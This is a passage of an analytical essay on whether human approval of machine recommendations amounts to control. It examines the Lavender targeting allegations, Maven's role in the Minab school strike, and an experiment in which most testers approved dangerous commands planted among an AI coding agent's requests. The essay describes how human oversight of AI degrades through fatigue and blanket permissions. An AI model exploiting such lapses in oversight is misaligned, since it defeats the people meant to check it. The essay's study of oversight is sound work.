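People seem warier of machines that give moral advice. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a 2025 field study of AI advisers in military decisions, many participants questioned whether a computer could understand right and wrong, and none of those with a robot adviser reported following it blindly. But people may not notice how much an adviser has influenced them, and targeting software rarely needs to give moral advice. It can classify a man as a fighter, and an officer who accepts this as fact may think little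 is left to decide.

### Lavender

The best-known allegations of empty approval concern Lavender, a system that the Israeli army used in Gaza. Abraham's investigation for the magazine +972, *Lavender* (2024), relied on anonymous Israeli intelligence officers. They said that the system marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, and that the army relied on it almost completely in the first weeks of the war (quoted in IMEMC). Officers did not have to examine why it had picked someone or look at the underlying intelligence. One source said they normally spent about "20 seconds" on a target before authorising a bombing, to make sure that the person was male (extract in Longreads, 2024).

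The army disputes this picture. It confirmed using AI to guide its operations but described the output as advice, with humans making the decisions (Philadelphia Inquirer, 2024). In a statement quoted by The Conversation, it said that analysts "must conduct independent examinations" to verify that each target meets the legal definitions. Both accounts could be true, because the army was describing a rule and Abraham's sources were describing what people did. Kahn and colleagues also think the early reports of decisions in seconds were probably wrong. Citing later reporting by the Washington Post, they say the results reflected how much uncertainty commanders had chosen to accept.

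It is therefore confirmed that the army used AI in choosing targets and that its stated rules required a human check. The figures of 20 seconds and 37,000 names come from anonymous sources, as does the error rate of about 10 per cent that +972 also reported. Nobody outside the army has been able to verify how long its officers typically spent on the check.

If the reported figures are right, checking that the person was male could catch only mistakes in which Lavender had marked a woman, and not those in which it had confused a man with a fighter, however careful the officer was. Longer checks were also possible. Checking 37,000 names takes about 206 hours at 20 seconds each and about 6,200 hours at ten minutes each. Forty officers could complete the ten-minute checks in about twenty working days.

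Kahn and colleagues' preferred account does not show that the officers at the screen were in control. If commanders set the confidence level required for the system to mark someone, they made the important choice. Like Himmelreich's commander, they controlled the risk of killing the wrong people, and they are the ones who have to justify that risk.

### AI-assisted targeting in Iran

On 28 February 2026, the United States and Israel began a war against Iran. American forces used the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines data from many sensors to help identify targets. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, reports that American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 within a month. Before the war, according to Kahn and colleagues, an American unit using Maven needed twenty people to match the performance of a targeting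 cell that had needed more than two thousand during the invasion of Iraq.

A thousand strikes in a day averages one every 86 seconds, though each approver may have had longer than that, since many teams work at once and planners had presumably prepared some targets long before. Former officials told O'Connor that the systems largely did what they were programmed to do, but that the humans behind them may have been unable to keep up.

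On the first day, two missiles hit a primary school in the town of Minab. A United Nations mission reported 157 deaths and found grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). The role of AI is much less certain than the deaths:

- Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the school site as a target.
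- Officials involved in an unpublished Pentagon review told Bloomberg that outdated intelligence, old satellite images, staff cuts and too much reliance on AI had contributed. Erfan (2026), in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, summarises these findings under a headline that goes further than they do.
- David Petraeus, a retired general, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision. The Pentagon has not confirmed this.

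The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* says that an inquiry began in March. Its findings were still unpublished in late October, so the public does not know who approved the strike, what they saw or how long they had.

If Bloomberg's account is right, Petraeus's belief is not very comforting. An approver who looked at the same outdated images as the software would have had no reason to object, even with an hour to review them. She would have needed a recent picture of the site, or a colleague whose job was to ask for one. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), a study for the monitoring group Airwars, found no evidence that Maven's early use in Somalia had reduced civilian harm there, although some people hope that software like it will make such mistakes rarer.

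### Approving what software agents do

Millions of people now face a milder version of the approver's problem at work. Claude Code, an Anthropic tool, uses an AI agent to write and run software. In manual mode, the agent asks the user for permission before running certain commands. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 per cent of these requests.

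That figure alone is weak evidence, because most of the requests are presumably harmless. Anthropic therefore had an outside firm run an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who did not know what it was measuring. Partway through a session, the firm replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after fifty or more requests. An automatic check blocked 89 per cent of the same commands.

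Anthropic was about to make the automatic check the default, so it had an interest in this result. The testers were also not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users. But neither fact easily explains the decline during a session, which fits the idea that people who approve things all day stop reading them.

A simple measure of what an approver adds is

*d* = P(refuse | bad proposal) − P(refuse | good proposal)

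If *d* is zero, her refusals are no better than random. Ordinary users of Claude Code refuse about 3 per cent of requests, and testers late in a session refused about 5 per cent of dangerous ones. These are different groups of people, but the comparison suggests that the testers' *d* was close to zero by then.

Users do reject larger requests, including 39 per cent of the plans the agent presents before starting work. They may often do so because they want something different, not because the plan is dangerous, but they seem to be reading it. It may therefore be better to ask people a few questions they can judge than hundreds they can't. The automatic check is a way of doing this, provided the user or her employer has decided what it should block. She gives up control over single commands but may gain control over whether she loses her files.

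### What an approval needs

These cases show several ways in which an approval can fail, and each suggests a condition that it must meet to count as control:

- **Understanding.** The approver knows what will happen and to whom, knows what kinds of mistake the machine makes, and has some evidence besides its recommendation. The participants with the robot lacked such evidence.
- **Time.** She has long enough to use that evidence, given everything else she has to approve that day. A minute for one proposal is not the same as a minute for each of three hundred.
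- **A real option to refuse.** Nothing happens if she says no, and saying no does not put her career at risk or merely send the proposal to someone more compliant.
- **Defined limits.** She can tell what she is approving and what would need a new decision.
- **Power to revoke.** If some time passes before the act, she or someone else can still call it off when the facts change.

The last condition cannot be absolute, but it matters more as the gap between approval and act grows. An order that no one can revoke needs tighter limits. The other conditions also come in degrees. For example, an approver may understand a proposal well enough to control whether a bridge is destroyed, but not well enough to control whether anyone is under it.

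The table applies the conditions to Lavender, as Abraham's sources described it, and to the requests of a software agent.

| Condition | An officer approving a name from Lavender | A user approving an agent's command |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding | Fails: the officer did not have to see the reasons or the intelligence | Partly met: the command is on the screen, but not everyone can read it |
| Time | Fails: about 20 seconds | Met for one request, doubtful for hundreds |
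| Option to refuse | Unclear: the officer could reject a name, but the sources' accounts don't settle what rejecting many would have cost | Met: refusing costs a short delay |
| Defined limits | Partly met: one named person, but not necessarily who else would die | Met for one command, but many users approve whole classes of them |
| Power to revoke | Unclear | Partly met: she can stop the agent but not undo every command |

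On this description, the officer did not control whether the army bombed the right people. If analysts carried out independent examinations, as the army says its rules require, that conclusion could be different. The disagreement about Lavender is mostly factual, and the army could help settle it by publishing how long its reviews take and how many proposals its officers reject.

The software user is a more awkward case. She could read each command, take her time and refuse without penalty, but she still lets most of the dangerous ones through. If she approves five requests a day, it seems right to say that she has control and uses it carelessly, like Wood with his thermostat. This is less convincing if she approves two hundred, because anyone who designs such a job can predict that her attention will fail. By June 2026, nearly half of active users of the command-line version had set rules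 that let the agent run almost any command without asking. They had given it something close to Hobbes's authority "without stint", though most of them probably only wanted to stop the interruptions.

An organisation therefore has to test whether its approvers catch mistakes, even when the conditions for approval look good on paper. It can plant bad proposals among the real ones, as Anthropic did in its experiment. Airports already test their security staff by inserting fake images of weapons into X-ray scans. An army could plant bad targets in the lists it uses for training, and reduce an officer's workload if she began to miss them.

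### Firing the weapon oneself

None of this favours a rule that the person who decides must also fire. Such a rule would leave an officer with the same list, the same screen and the same 20 seconds. Holbrook's participants chose for themselves whether to launch the missile, rather than approving an attack for a robot to carry out. The robot only gave an opinion, yet when it disagreed with them, they did as it suggested more than half the time.

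The missiles that hit Minab were Tomahawks, according to Erfan. Crews usually launch these from ships or submarines, often hundreds of kilometres from the target, which they cannot see. Whoever launched them performed the act, but very probably knew less about the building than the people who had put it on the target list. The launch crew may have been able to refuse, but had no reason to.

People can fail the conditions even when no machine misleads them. In 1988, the crew of the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people on board. By Kahn and colleagues' account, the ship's computer had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, overrode it with their own mistaken judgement. An approver who trusted the computer would have saved the passengers. The crew decided on the attack and carried it out themselves, but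 they had only minutes, believed something false, and could do nothing for the passengers once they learned the truth.

### Keeping someone to take the blame

An approver who controls nothing may still be useful to her superiors as someone to blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish introduced the term "moral crumple zone" for this role. A car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash. Elish worries that the human nearest to an automated system can protect the system and the organisation behind it by absorbing the blame when it fails, despite having had little control over what it did.

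In 2018, an Uber self-driving test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Prosecutors found no basis for charging the company, while the safety driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment. She was partly to blame, because she had been looking at her phone. But Uber had given her a job that people are known to do badly, sitting alone for hours and watching a machine that seldom needs intervention.

Filler sees the same danger in armies. Operators can be held liable for decisions they have no practical ability to intervene in, while senior leaders say they knew too little to be responsible. Filler calls this a "moral car wash", in which confidence scores and layers of procedure let a leader feel that a killing was technically authorised and not really hers. Filler proposes an old naval rule as the remedy. If a ship collides through negligence while its captain is asleep, the navy removes her from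 command, because it was her job to build a crew that could act responsibly without her.

That seems a good model for people who design an approver's job. An officer who had the evidence, the time and the freedom to refuse but didn't bother to look deserves blame for what she approved. If she lacked them, most of the blame belongs to whoever set her workload and decided what she would see. She may still deserve some blame if she knew her approval was empty and told nobody.

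Removing the approver altogether would stop an army from using her to deflect blame, but it would also let through the mistakes she does catch, and 13.6 per cent of a large number can be many lives. Requiring her to fire the weapon herself would probably make her position worse. Kahn and colleagues cite research showing that people blame harmful actions more than equally harmful failures to act, and it would be even easier to forget who gave her the list.
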